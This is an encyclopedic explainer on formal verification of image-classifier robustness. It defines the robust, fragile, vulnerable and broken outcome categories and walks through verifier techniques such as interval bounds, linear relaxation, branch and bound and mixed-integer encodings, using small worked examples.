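# Outcome categories in formal verification of neural network robustness: robust, fragile, vulnerable and broken

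## Classifiers, perturbations and what a verifier proves

Formal verification of neural network robustness uses mathematical proof to determine whether a classifier gives the same answer when its input changes slightly. The classifier is usually an image recogniser, the change is usually a small shift in the brightness of some pixels, and the program that looks for the proof is called a verifier. The field grew out of the discovery in the early 2010s that networks with very high accuracy on ordinary pictures often misclassify copies altered too slightly for a person to see. The verifier's result and whether the classifier labelled the original input correctly together determine whether a test input is categorised as robust, fragile, vulnerable or broken.

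### Scores, labels and margins

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers, computes a score for each possible label, and returns the label with the highest score. The usual small example is MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each picture has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so the classifier takes 784 brightness values and computes ten scores, one per digit. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, assumes that two scores never tie for first place, which is harmless nearly everywhere.

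In a neural network, the function is a chain of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and adds a constant to each sum. A non-linear step is applied between layers, most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training fixes the weights and constants, so they are all known when verification starts.

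Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, use a ReLU network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two labels, 0 and 1. The first layer and its ReLUs compute

a = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and b = max(0, x₁ − x₂),

and the last layer computes the scores

score of label 0 = a + b + 0.5
score of label 1 = 2a − b − 1.

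At the input (0.3, 0.4) the two sums are 0.7 and −0.1, so a = 0.7 and b = 0. The scores are then 1.2 and 0.4, and the network returns label 0.

How safely label 0 wins is a matter of the margin: the score of a chosen reference label minus the highest score of any other label. In the notation of Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, with f_k(x) for the score of label k and y for the reference label, the margin is

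μ(x) = min over k ≠ y of [ f_y(x) − f_k(x) ].

The margin is positive when the reference label scores highest, negative when another label scores higher, and zero at a tie. In the small network, with label 0 as the reference, the margin is 1.5 − a + 2b, which equals 2 at (0.3, 0.4).

### What counts as a small change

The perturbation set of an input contains every input that counts as a slight change of it, and it must be defined before anyone can prove anything about such changes. The most common choice is the L-infinity set, in which each coordinate may change by at most ε, independently of the others. For the two-input network this is a square around the point, and for an MNIST picture it is a box in 784 dimensions. In Albarghouthi's example, brightness ranges from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.1, so a picture belongs to the set if no pixel differs from the original by more than 0.1. The set includes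 a picture that is uniformly a little brighter and one with a faint speckle over every pixel.

A faint speckle added to an image can change the label a network gives it. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy altered a photograph and tested it on a network called GoogLeNet. Digital images often store brightness in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, and they changed brightness values by about the smallest such step, so 120 would become 119 or 121. The label went from "panda" to "gibbon", according to the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019). An input that differs only slightly from a correctly classified one but gets a wrong label is called an adversarial example.

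Goodfellow and colleagues use a weighted sum to explain how small changes to an input can have a large effect. Suppose the sum has n inputs and weights of average size m. Changing each input by ε in the direction that raises the sum increases it by ε × m × n. With 784 pixels, an average weight of 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the increase is 7.84, although no pixel has changed by more than a tenth of its range. With the same ε and average weight, the increase is larger for images with more pixels. This near-linear behaviour may not explain every adversarial example, but a ReLU network consists largely of such sums and is susceptible to the same kind of perturbation.

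### Why testing cannot settle it

Checking stability by running the network on every perturbed copy of a picture, to see whether the label ever changes, is impractical because there are too many copies. If each pixel of an MNIST picture can keep its value or move one grey level up or down, the three allowed values for each of 784 pixels give 3^784 pictures, roughly 10^374.

That count is slightly too high. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that pixel values in a perturbed image must stay between 0 and 255, so a fully black pixel can only get brighter, and MNIST images are mostly black background. But even if every pixel were at one end of its range, there would still be 2^784 possible images, about 10^236. One grey level is also a very small ε. At Albarghouthi's ε of 0.1, a mid-grey pixel has 51 allowed values instead of three. Most verifiers treat brightness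 as a real number, which makes the perturbation set infinite.

A million random perturbations without a change of label are weaker evidence of robustness than they seem, even though ordinary programs aren't tested on every input either, because harmful perturbations are very different from typical ones. If all 784 weights in the earlier weighted sum have a size of exactly 0.1, and each pixel moves up or down by 0.1 at random, most of the changes cancel and the sum typically shifts by about 0.28 (one standard deviation). The worst case is a shift of 7.84, which is 28 times as large, and random sampling will practically never find it.

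Goodfellow and colleagues found the same effect when they trained networks on perturbed MNIST images. A network trained only on ordinary images misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial examples. Training on images with random noise added barely changed the error rate, which was 86.2% or 90.4% depending on the kind of noise. Training on adversarial examples reduced it to 17.9%.

So testers use adversarial attacks, which follow the network's gradients towards a change of label and are far better than random sampling at finding one. A successful attack proves that a label-changing input exists, but if the attack fails, such an input may still exist. *SoundnessBench* (2024) builds on this limitation with a test suite of 26 networks, trained to contain a total of 206 planted inputs with wrong labels that adversarial attacks would tend to miss.

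### The verification query

A verifier reasons about the whole perturbation set at once. Given an input x₀, a size ε and a reference label y, the query is:

**Is min { μ(x) : x in the perturbation set of x₀ } greater than 0?**

If the smallest margin in the set is positive, the network assigns the reference label to every point in the set. Troxell and colleagues use this condition as their query. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, require only that the margin be at least 0, which allows ties. The difference in reference label matters more. Troxell and colleagues use the true label of x₀, whereas Szász and colleagues use the label the network gives x₀. These labels differ only when the network misclassifies x₀, and the choice between them then changes the query.

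The small network shows both possible answers. Around (0.3, 0.4) with ε = 0.3, x₁ runs from 0 to 0.6 and x₂ from 0.1 to 0.7. Their sum never exceeds 1.3, so a is at most 1.3, and b is never negative. The margin 1.5 − a + 2b is therefore at least 0.2 everywhere in the square. This proves the property for infinitely many inputs without running the network on any of them. With ε = 0.5, the square includes the point (0.8, 0.9), where a = 1.7 and b = 0. The scores there are 2.2 and 2.4, so the network outputs label 1. This point is a counterexample, meaning an input in the perturbation set on which the property fails. Nobody can find the right bound by eye for a network with thousands of ReLUs, so a verifier is used to find it.

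A proof rules out a change of label anywhere in the set, including at points that testing might miss. It doesn't cover points just outside the set, as the jump from 0.3 to 0.5 shows. It also applies to the network as a mathematical function on real numbers. Szász and colleagues stress that a deployed network computes with rounded numbers, where even the order of additions can change the result, so a proof about the function may not hold for the running program.

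A counterexample establishes much less. It doesn't show how many other points fail, or whether a smaller change to the input would also have caused a failure. But anyone can check it by running the network on it, and the organisers of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, rely on this. The true answer to a query is generally unknown in advance, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must therefore supply a counterexample that the organisers can confirm by running it.

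A verifier may also return no answer. The competition awards 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and none for an undecided query, and deducts 150 points for a wrong answer.

The terms in tool output can seem reversed because the competition's specification files describe a counterexample rather than the desired behaviour. "Satisfiable" (SAT) means that a counterexample exists, and "unsatisfiable" (UNSAT) means that none exists, so the desired behaviour is verified. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining network decisions, follows the same convention.

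### Sound and complete

A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof of a false property. It is complete if, with enough time and memory, it proves or disproves every property it is given.

The proviso about time matters because verifying robustness for ordinary ReLU networks is decidable but NP-complete, as Singh and colleagues note. In the worst case, the running time of every known method can grow extremely fast with the size of the network. The developers of PyRAT, one of the competing tools, include the same proviso when they claim completeness for ReLU networks in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The competition sets a time limit on every query, and a complete verifier that reaches the limit returns nothing more useful than an incomplete one.

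Many sound verifiers are incomplete. They compute bounds guaranteed to enclose the network's true scores, but according to *FAME*, those bounds may be too loose to prove a true property. The verifier must then return "don't know".

Szász and colleagues define completeness more narrowly, as answering "true" whenever the property is true. They point out that even an adversarial attack is complete by this definition if it answers "true" whenever it finds no counterexample, because there is none to find when the property is true. The attack is still unsound, because it also answers "true" when a counterexample exists but the search misses it. Completeness in this sense is easy to achieve, and a "true" answer proves the property only if the verifier is sound.

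Even a sound proof establishes a property of only one specific input. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, call such a property local and contrast it with global robustness over a population of inputs. Global properties would give stronger guarantees, but Singh and colleagues point out that they are hard to write down for images, where a single pixel has no clear meaning of its own. The usual practice is to check the local property separately for many inputs, so a competition benchmark with 100 MNIST images contains 100 queries. Each answer holds for one input, one perturbation set and one reference label, and changing any of the three makes a new query.

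## Robust, fragile, vulnerable and broken: the definitions

A classifier can be proved to give the same label throughout a perturbation set even if that label is wrong. In *Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Ranzato and Zanella (2020) asked whether each test input's label was the same throughout its perturbation set and whether it was correct, and they named the four possible combinations. They studied decision trees rather than neural networks. A decision tree classifies an input through yes-or-no tests, such as whether a certain pixel is brighter than some threshold, and a tree ensemble combines the scores or votes of many trees.

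### Stability, correctness and the four ratios

Their Definition 3.1 concerns stability. Take a classifier C, an input x, and a set N of inputs that includes x. The classifier is stable on N when

C(N) = C(x).

Here C(x) is the classifier's answer at x, and C(N) is the set of all its answers in N. If the two are equal, no point in N receives a label that x doesn't also receive. In practice N is the perturbation set of x, written P(x). The MNIST experiments used the L-infinity set with ε equal to one grey level.

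The true label of x appears nowhere in this definition. It matters only for correctness, which compares C(x) with the true label and ignores the rest of the perturbation set. Over a test set T, the two conditions combine into four ratios:

robustness = |{x ∈ T : C is correct on x and stable on P(x)}| / |T|

fragility = |{x ∈ T : C is correct on x and not stable on P(x)}| / |T|

vulnerability = |{x ∈ T : C is not correct on x and stable on P(x)}| / |T|

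breakage = |{x ∈ T : C is not correct on x and not stable on P(x)}| / |T|

The vertical bars count the members of a set, so every ratio is a share of all the test inputs, right and wrong ones together. Neural-network papers usually report the first ratio as robust accuracy. The nouns describe a classifier's results on a whole test set, and the matching adjectives describe a single input:

| | Stable | Not stable | Row total |
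|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | robust | fragile | accuracy |
| **Incorrect** | vulnerable | broken | error |
| **Column total** | stability | instability | 100% |

The network gives a vulnerable input the wrong label, and no perturbation in the set can change that label. "Vulnerable" is the name most likely to mislead, because in ordinary English it suggests something an attacker can easily harm, which fits a fragile input better.

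### How the shares add up

The network classifies every test input either correctly or incorrectly, and its prediction is either stable or not. Each input therefore belongs to exactly one cell of the table, even if a verifier fails to determine which one, and the four shares add up to 100%.

The row and column totals give three identities:

accuracy = robustness + fragility

stability = robustness + vulnerability

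error = vulnerability + breakage

The identity for accuracy holds because each correct input is either stable or unstable. The other two hold because each stable input is either correct or incorrect, and each incorrect input is either stable or unstable. For example, in one of Ranzato and Zanella's small forests, 18.0% of the MNIST test images were robust and 58.1% were fragile, giving an accuracy of 76.1%.

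Accuracy and stability alone don't determine the four shares. Suppose that a classifier has an accuracy of 90% and a stability of 70%. The two groups must overlap in at least 60% of the test set, because their shares add up to 160%, and they can't overlap in more than 70%. With 60% robust, 30% are fragile, 10% are vulnerable and none are broken, so every error is stable. With 70% robust, 20% are fragile, none are vulnerable and 10% are broken, so every error is unstable. Anyone who also knows the robustness can find the rest by subtraction:

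fragility = accuracy − robustness

vulnerability = stability − robustness

breakage = 100% − accuracy − stability + robustness

The identities also show which outcomes a training method rewards. Ranzato and Zanella (2020), in *Genetic Adversarial Training of Decision Trees*, trained trees to maximise a weighted sum of accuracy and stability. In one illustration, accuracy had a weight of 0.9 and stability a weight of 0.1, so a robust input scores 1, a fragile input 0.9, a vulnerable input 0.1 and a broken input 0. A tree therefore scores slightly higher if its errors are stable. If robustness replaced stability in the sum, all errors would score 0. Ranzato and Zanella preferred stability because they considered it the more comprehensive measure.

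### An example on a line

Consider a classifier whose input is a single number. It answers A below 2 and B from 2 upwards. With ε = 0.5, the perturbation set of an input x runs from x − 0.5 to x + 0.5, both ends included. Here are four test inputs whose true label is A:

| Input | Perturbation set | Label at the input | Labels in the set | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 to 1.5 | A | A | robust |
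| 1.8 | 1.3 to 2.3 | A | A and B | fragile |
| 3.0 | 2.5 to 3.5 | B | B | vulnerable |
| 2.2 | 1.7 to 2.7 | B | A and B | broken |

Each ratio is 25% on this test set, so accuracy, stability and error are all 50%.

The classifier is equally stable around 1.0 and 3.0, so only their true labels make 1.0 robust and 3.0 vulnerable. Correcting the true label of 3.0 to B would make it robust, and the same correction would make 2.2 fragile. Correcting a true label can move an input only within its column of the two-by-two table.

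If every point on the line has true label A, inputs below 1.5 are robust. Inputs from 1.5 up to 2 are fragile, because their perturbation sets include points classified as B. Inputs from 2 up to 2.5 are broken, and those from 2.5 onwards are vulnerable. The unstable inputs, which are the fragile and broken ones, form a band of width 2ε around the point where the classification changes. The vulnerable inputs are the errors furthest from that point.

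A band of this kind is hard to avoid. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, summarise an argument by Leino and co-authors that no classifier can be stable at every point unless it is degenerate, because some points always lie arbitrarily close to a decision boundary. For example, a classifier on the whole line that uses both labels must switch labels somewhere, and inputs close to the switch are unstable. The measured shares therefore depend on where the test inputs lie.

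Because the example has only two labels, every broken input has in its perturbation set an input that the network labels correctly, since any answer other than B must be A. With ten digits, this is not guaranteed. Suppose a network reads a picture of a 7 as a 1, and some perturbation changes the answer to 4. The picture is broken even if no perturbation in the set makes the network answer 7.

### Ties

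The equation C(N) = C(x) compares sets of labels. Ranzato and Zanella's classifier returns every label with the highest score, usually one but possibly more, and C(N) is the union of these sets over all inputs in N. Ties can easily occur in tree ensembles where each tree casts one vote, because the totals are whole numbers.

In their example, a forest of 100 trees correctly classifies an MNIST picture as a 7. Their verifier, silva, found a copy in which no pixel differs by more than one grey level and for which 2 and 7 tie. The set of top labels is {7} for the original picture, while the union over the perturbation set includes both 2 and 7. Because these sets differ, the original is unstable and therefore fragile, although 7 is still among the top labels of the altered copy. A program that has to print one label might break the tie in favour of 7, and a tester who watched only its output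 would see no change. Definition 3.1 uses the whole set of top labels, so the category doesn't depend on how a program breaks ties.

An input with a single top label is stable exactly when that label's margin is above zero everywhere in the perturbation set. The tied copy of the 7 would satisfy the weaker condition used by Szász and colleagues, which requires only a margin of at least zero.

Researchers who study neural networks usually assume that ties don't occur. Albarghouthi and *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) both make this assumption. It rarely affects the category. A ReLU network's scores vary continuously, so if its answer changes from 7 to 2 somewhere in the perturbation set, the margin of 7 passes through zero on the way. The set then contains both a tie and a change of label, and the input is unstable under either convention. How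 ties are treated affects the category only when the perturbation set touches the decision boundary without crossing it.

Such a case arises on the line if the classifier returns both labels at exactly 2 and behaves as before everywhere else. The perturbation set of 2.5, which runs from 2.0 to 3.0, then has a tie at its left end, so 2.5 changes from vulnerable to broken.

In their paper on genetic training, Ranzato and Zanella count an unperturbed input as correctly classified only if the true label is the classifier's sole answer, so a tie between the true label and another is an error. They also word stability slightly differently there, requiring C(x′) = C(x) for every x′ in the perturbation set instead of comparing C(x) with the union.

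The two wordings agree whenever x has a single label. If the union is {7}, the classifier's answer at every point in the set must be {7}, because it always returns at least one label. The wordings can disagree when x is tied. On the altered line, the classifier's answer at 2.0 and the union over the set from 1.5 to 2.5 are both {A, B}. Under Definition 3.1, this input is stable, and hence vulnerable, even though every other point in its set gets a single label. Under the point-by-point wording, it is unstable, and hence broken, which fits the ordinary idea of stability better. The input is an error under both wordings, so the choice between them does not affect robustness or fragility.

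### Other names and what they lose

Some papers call a prediction "robust" if it is stable, while others also require it to be correct. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) defines a neural network as locally robust at an input if its answer is the same at every point within ε, regardless of the true label. Wang and colleagues collect several other stability definitions in their survey. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) applies the word to correct predictions that don't change, and Cazzaro (2022), in *Resilience Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers*, also requires both correctness and stability. Ranzato and Zanella use both meanings in their genetic training paper. Their introduction calls a classifier robust if it assigns the same class throughout a perturbation, but their formal definitions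 also require that class to be correct.

If "robust" means stable, the inputs 1.0 and 3.0 on the line both count as robust, although the classifier is wrong about one of them. In an extreme case, a classifier that labels every MNIST picture 7 is 100% robust by this definition, because its answer never changes, yet it labels only about a tenth of the pictures correctly. In the four-way scheme, about 10% of the inputs are robust and about 90% vulnerable. Measuring stability by itself is still useful because it doesn't require the true labels. The problem is calling the result robustness, which many readers take to include correctness.

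Other researchers run the check only on inputs that the classifier gets right. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) does this for a network that sorts images into aircraft, vehicles, persons and images with no object. It checks whether small changes in noise, brightness or contrast can cause a correctly classified image to be misclassified. This separates robust inputs from fragile ones, but it doesn't show whether the classifier's errors are stable, so a reader can't work out its overall stability from the results.

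The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), uses the term "stability", which it defines as the extent to which a network's output stays the same when its inputs change. For a classifier, the standard also gives a yes-or-no criterion of whether a particular decision holds for every input in a stated domain. This criterion is close to Definition 3.1, and so is Urban's "local prediction stability" in *Static Analysis for Machine Learning*.

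The standard still takes some account of correctness. ISO/IEC notes that anyone who applies the criterion needs prior information about the expected output. Its example of a local robustness property starts from an image that the network correctly classifies as a car, and requires the same answer for every rotation of up to 5 degrees. An image that meets this requirement is robust in the four-way sense. The term "stability" avoids the double meaning of "robust", but it covers both robust and vulnerable inputs, so a stability figure alone doesn't show how many of the stable answers were right. The standard's list of terms has no separate name for a stable error.

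The meaning of "fragility" also varies. *Fragility, Robustness and Antifragility in Deep Learning* (2023) uses the word to describe how a whole network's performance responds to stress, which may be an adversarial attack or a systematic change inside the network. A fragile network in this sense differs from a fragile input, so a figure for one can't be used for the other.

A list of only robust, fragile and broken has no separate category for stable errors. If "broken" still means incorrect and unstable, the input 3.0 on the line has no category, and the shares add up to only 75%. The missing inputs are errors that nobody could find by making small changes and checking whether the answer changes.

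If "broken" means any error, the shares add up to 100% again and accuracy is still the sum of robustness and fragility. But 3.0 and 2.2 can no longer be told apart, and the classifier's stability can no longer be calculated exactly. From 60% robust, 30% fragile and 10% broken in this wider sense, a reader can conclude only that stability is between 60% and 70%. The loss of information is small for classifiers with few stable errors, such as Ranzato and Zanella's MNIST forests, where vulnerable inputs never exceeded 2.2%. It would be large for the classifier that always outputs 7, since nine-tenths of its inputs would be called broken although its output never changes.

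### From tree ensembles to neural networks

The four names don't seem to have spread to neural-network verification. The clearest case of reuse is *Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles against Real-World Composite Geometric Perturbations* (Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2023), which is also about tree ensembles. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani credit Ranzato and Zanella with the four ratios and built the ratios into VoTE, a tree-ensemble verifier that Ranzato and Zanella had earlier compared with silva.

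Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani instead combined rotation, shifting or scaling of an image with a change in lighting, and computed the resulting range of possible values for each pixel. Their classifier also returns exactly one label for every input, so ties never arise. Neither difference required them to alter the four definitions.

The definitions do not depend on trees. Ranzato and Zanella define a classifier as any function that assigns at least one label to every input, typically the label or labels with the highest score, so neural networks are included. Trees become important only later in the paper, in the explanation of how silva calculates which leaves, or end points, of each tree a perturbation set can reach. A neural-network verifier needs a different calculation to establish stability, but the result has the same meaning.

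The two-input ReLU network of Singh and colleagues can produce all four categories at a single point. At (0.3, 0.4) it outputs label 0, and this output is stable for ε = 0.3 but not for ε = 0.5. If the true label is 0, the input is robust at the smaller ε and fragile at the larger one. If the true label is 1, the input is vulnerable at the smaller ε and broken at the larger one.

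## How a verifier assigns an input to a category

Checking whether a network labels a test input correctly takes a single run. Settling whether the label is stable takes either a counterexample or a proof, and nearly all the computing time goes into finding one or the other. A typical procedure has five steps:

1. Run the network on the unperturbed input and compare its label with the true one. Record the input as correct or incorrect, and use the network's own label as the reference label from here on.
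2. Search the perturbation set for a counterexample with a gradient attack. If the attack reaches a point where the margin is zero or negative, the input is not stable, and the procedure ends.
3. If the attack fails, compute a lower bound on the margin, a number that the margin can't fall below anywhere in the set. If the bound is positive, the input is stable.
4. If the bound is zero or negative, split the problem into smaller cases and bound the margin in each. A case with a positive bound is finished. Search the others for a counterexample and split them again if necessary.
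5. Stop when every case has a positive bound, when a counterexample turns up, or when the time limit expires.

The attack comes first because it is cheap, and a success makes the search for a proof unnecessary. Together, the label comparison and the verdict give the category:

| | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | robust | fragile | robust or fragile |
| **Incorrect** | vulnerable | broken | vulnerable or broken |

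Step 1 fixes the row before verification starts, so an expired time limit leaves at most two candidates.

### An attack and interval bounds on a two-input network

A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is enough to show every step. It computes

a = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and b = max(0, x₂ − x₁),

and gives label 0 a score of 1 and label 1 a score of a + b. At the input (0, 0), both ReLUs output zero and label 0 wins. With label 0 as the reference, the margin is

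m = 1 − a − b.

At most one of a and b is positive at any point, and their sum is the distance between x₁ and x₂. In the L-infinity set of size ε around (0, 0), that distance is at most 2ε, so the smallest margin is 1 − 2ε. The margin reaches zero at ε = 0.5, which is the input's critical radius, the perturbation size at which its classification first stops being stable. No such formula is available for a network of realistic size, but here it gives the correct answers for checking each method.

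The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It moves the input in small steps in the direction that lowers the margin, and pulls back any coordinate that leaves the perturbation set. If it starts exactly at (0, 0), it doesn't move, because both ReLUs are at their kink and software normally takes the slope there to be zero. From a nearby point such as (0.1, 0), it raises x₁ and lowers x₂. With ε = 0.6, it ends in the corner (0.6, −0.6), where a = 1.2, b = 0 and m = −0.2. The network outputs label 1 there, so the point is a counterexample.

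Because the starting point matters, attacks usually start many times from random points. One example in the documentation for MATLAB's robustness-checking function, *verifyNetworkRobustness*, uses 100 restarts. With ε = 0.4, no number of restarts would help, because the attack can get no further than a corner such as (0.4, −0.4), where the margin is still 0.2.

Interval bounds are the simplest way to look for a proof. The method takes a lower and an upper limit for each input and passes them through the network one operation at a time, which yields limits for the margin. For ε = 0.4:

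- x₁ and x₂ both lie between −0.4 and 0.4.
- x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ both lie between −0.8 and 0.8.
- a and b both lie between 0 and 0.8.
- m is at least 1 − 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.6.

This bound is inconclusive, although the true minimum is 0.2. The calculation allows a and b to be 0.8 at the same time, which would require x₁ to be both larger and smaller than x₂. In general, intervals give a lower bound of 1 − 4ε where the true minimum is 1 − 2ε, so they prove stability only below ε = 0.25, half the critical radius.

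| ε | True smallest margin | Interval bound | Intervals alone | Full procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | proved | proved |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.6 | undecided | proved |
| 0.6 | −0.2 | −1.4 | undecided | refuted |

The bound is negative both at 0.4, where the input is stable, and at 0.6, where it isn't, so a negative bound is inconclusive. Used this way, interval bounds can prove that an input is stable but not that it is unstable. An attack can prove only instability, by finding a counterexample.

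### Linear relaxation

CROWN and related methods replace each ReLU with two straight lines, an upper bound and a lower bound. They start from the same input limits as interval arithmetic but pass bounds forward as formulas in the network's variables, which can preserve dependencies between ReLUs.

Write z for x₁ − x₂. At ε = 0.4, z runs from −0.8 to 0.8, and a = max(0, z) runs from 0 to 0.8. The line joining the two ends is z/2 + 0.4, and it never falls below the ReLU. The other ReLU has −z as its input, which gives

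a ≤ z/2 + 0.4 and b ≤ −z/2 + 0.4.

Adding the two lines cancels z, so a + b is at most 0.8. Then m is at least 0.2, and the input is stable. Intervals failed to prove this, but the relaxation proves it without any splitting. On this network, the relaxation gives the exact minimum for every ε, because the lines touch the ReLUs at the two ends of the range, where the margin is smallest.

Each line used to approximate a ReLU leaves a gap between itself and the function, and these gaps add up. The resulting loss of precision generally grows with the network's depth and with ε, according to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025).

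Some of that loss is avoidable, because the verifier can choose the lower line. Any line s × z with a slope s between 0 and 1 stays on or below max(0, z). Suppose another network has the margin 0.3 + max(0, z) − z/2, with z again between −0.8 and 0.8. This margin never falls below 0.3. With s = 0 or s = 1, the relaxation gives a bound of only −0.1, but with s = ½ the z terms cancel and the bound is exactly 0.3. CROWN sets each slope by a fixed rule. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for the slopes that give the best bound, which takes more time and memory.

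A still tighter relaxation uses semidefinite programming (SDP), which also constrains products of the network's variables and is far slower. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki and Adibi (2026) took an MNIST image of an 8 and bounded the lead of 8 over each of the other nine digits. With some of the SDP constraints left out, eight of the bounds were positive, but the bound on the lead over 2 was −0.0355, so the query was undecided. Restoring the missing constraints raised that bound to 0.1793, and the image was certified.

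A non-positive bound from a relaxation leaves the query open, so a critical radius measured this way can be too low. In its documentation, MathWorks tests perturbations from 0 to 0.1 in steps of 0.005 on one image of a digit, using the default CROWN bounds, and the largest that the function verifies is 0.06. This is a lower limit on the critical radius, as 0.25 was for intervals on the two-input network, although the documentation describes it as the maximum perturbation that leaves the predicted class unchanged.

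### Branch and bound

When a bound is inconclusive, a verifier can split the problem into cases that are easier to bound. In the two-input network, the obvious split is on the sign of z. If z is zero or positive, then a = z and b = 0, so m = 1 − z. At ε = 0.4, z is at most 0.8, so m is at least 0.2. By symmetry, the same bound holds when z is negative. The two cases cover the whole perturbation set, so m is at least 0.2 throughout it. Interval arithmetic without the split could not prove that m stays positive.

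The same split gives the answer for ε = 0.6. In the first case the margin is again 1 − z, but z now goes up to 1.2, so the smallest margin is −0.2, at (0.6, −0.6). This minimum is exact and occurs at a real input, because the network is linear once the state of every ReLU is known. Branch and bound would therefore have found the counterexample even if the attack had missed it. The method is complete for ReLU networks because, in the worst case, it keeps splitting until no undetermined ReLUs remain and the minimum in each case is exact.

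An undetermined ReLU is one whose input can be positive or negative within the perturbation set. (Verification papers call it "unstable", a term unrelated to unstable classification.) The two-input network has two of them, and one split determines both because their inputs are opposites. Usually each needs its own split, so 20 undetermined ReLUs can produce 2²⁰ cases, about a million. Good bounds reduce that number by letting the verifier close many cases before all their ReLUs are determined. β-CROWN improves the bounds inside each case by adding the split conditions to the linear relaxation. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines this with adjustable slopes.

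A verifier can also split the input ranges. At ε = 0.4, halving the ranges of x₁ and x₂ cuts the square into four smaller squares, and interval arithmetic gives a margin of at least 0.2 on each. This works well for a network with a few inputs, but halving the range of every pixel in an MNIST image once would create 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes.

None of these calculations used the true label of the input (0, 0). As with the network of Singh and colleagues, the label only determines which pair of categories applies. The input is robust at ε = 0.4 and fragile at ε = 0.6 if its label is 0, and vulnerable at ε = 0.4 and broken at ε = 0.6 if its label is 1.

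Ranzato and Zanella's silva uses a similar kind of splitting for tree ensembles. It starts with the perturbation set as a single box and finds which leaves of each tree the box can reach. These leaves give a range for every label's score, and silva eliminates a label if its highest possible score is below another label's lowest. If only the original label remains, the box needs no more work. If the original label has been eliminated, every point in the box is a counterexample, and silva returns the whole box. Otherwise, it takes the next tree, cuts the box along the boundaries of the reachable leaves, and repeats the check on the pieces. Ordinary trees compare one pixel at a time with a threshold, so boxes represent their leaves exactly, and Ranzato and Zanella prove that the method is complete under this condition. silva first checks the boxes that seem most likely to contain a counterexample.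 This saves time only on unstable inputs, since a proof of stability has to cover every box.

### Exact encodings

Instead of writing its own splitting procedure, a verifier can translate the network and the property into constraints and give them to a general-purpose solver. MIPVerify, a verifier from 2019, uses a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each undetermined ReLU gets a variable p that can only be 0 or 1. For the first ReLU of the two-input network at ε = 0.6, where z lies between −1.2 and 1.2, the constraints are

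a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ 1.2p and a ≤ z + 1.2(1 − p).

If p = 1, the second and fourth constraints force a to equal z. If p = 0, the first and third force a to be zero. The constraints therefore represent the ReLU exactly. Constraints of the same form encode the second ReLU, and a final constraint, 1 − a − b ≤ 0, requires the classification to fail.

The solver then looks for values that satisfy all the constraints. Such values exist at ε = 0.6, where x₁ and x₂ form a counterexample, but not at ε = 0.4, which proves stability. The failure constraint includes zero, so a tie counts as a counterexample, as it does under Ranzato and Zanella's definition.

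MIPVerify also has the solver find the counterexample nearest to the original input. On the two-input network with ε = 0.6, that would be (0.5, −0.5) or its mirror image, which gives the critical radius as well as the verdict. Finding the nearest counterexample takes more work than assigning a category requires, and Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen set their solver to stop at the first one. Either way, the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of undetermined ReLUs. MIPVerify therefore solves smaller optimisation problems before the main one to find the range of each ReLU's input. Any ReLU whose input can't change sign needs no p.

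Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) start from a logical formula that contains arithmetic and can state directly that either z ≥ 0 and a = z, or z ≤ 0 and a = 0. In *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) used Marabou, a verifier of this type, on two networks that detect faults in a satellite's reaction wheels, the spinning discs that turn the satellite. Each network has one hidden layer of 10 ReLUs and assigns one of four labels: no anomaly, or an anomaly at one of three levels of urgency.

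Like the competition's specification files, Marabou's queries describe a counterexample. A solution to a query gives an input in the set that gets a particular other label. With four labels, each test input needs three queries, each with 13 constraints over 60 variables. The classification is stable if none of the three has a solution. At this size, Marabou always returned an answer.

One of its counterexamples came from the perturbation set of a histogram that the network assigned to the first urgency level. The network assigned the counterexample to the second level. Longuet and colleagues tested only correctly classified inputs, so the original histogram is fragile. The category depends on how finely the labels divide the anomalies. The robustness rates improved when Longuet and colleagues merged the three urgency levels and counted only confusions between "anomaly" and "no anomaly".

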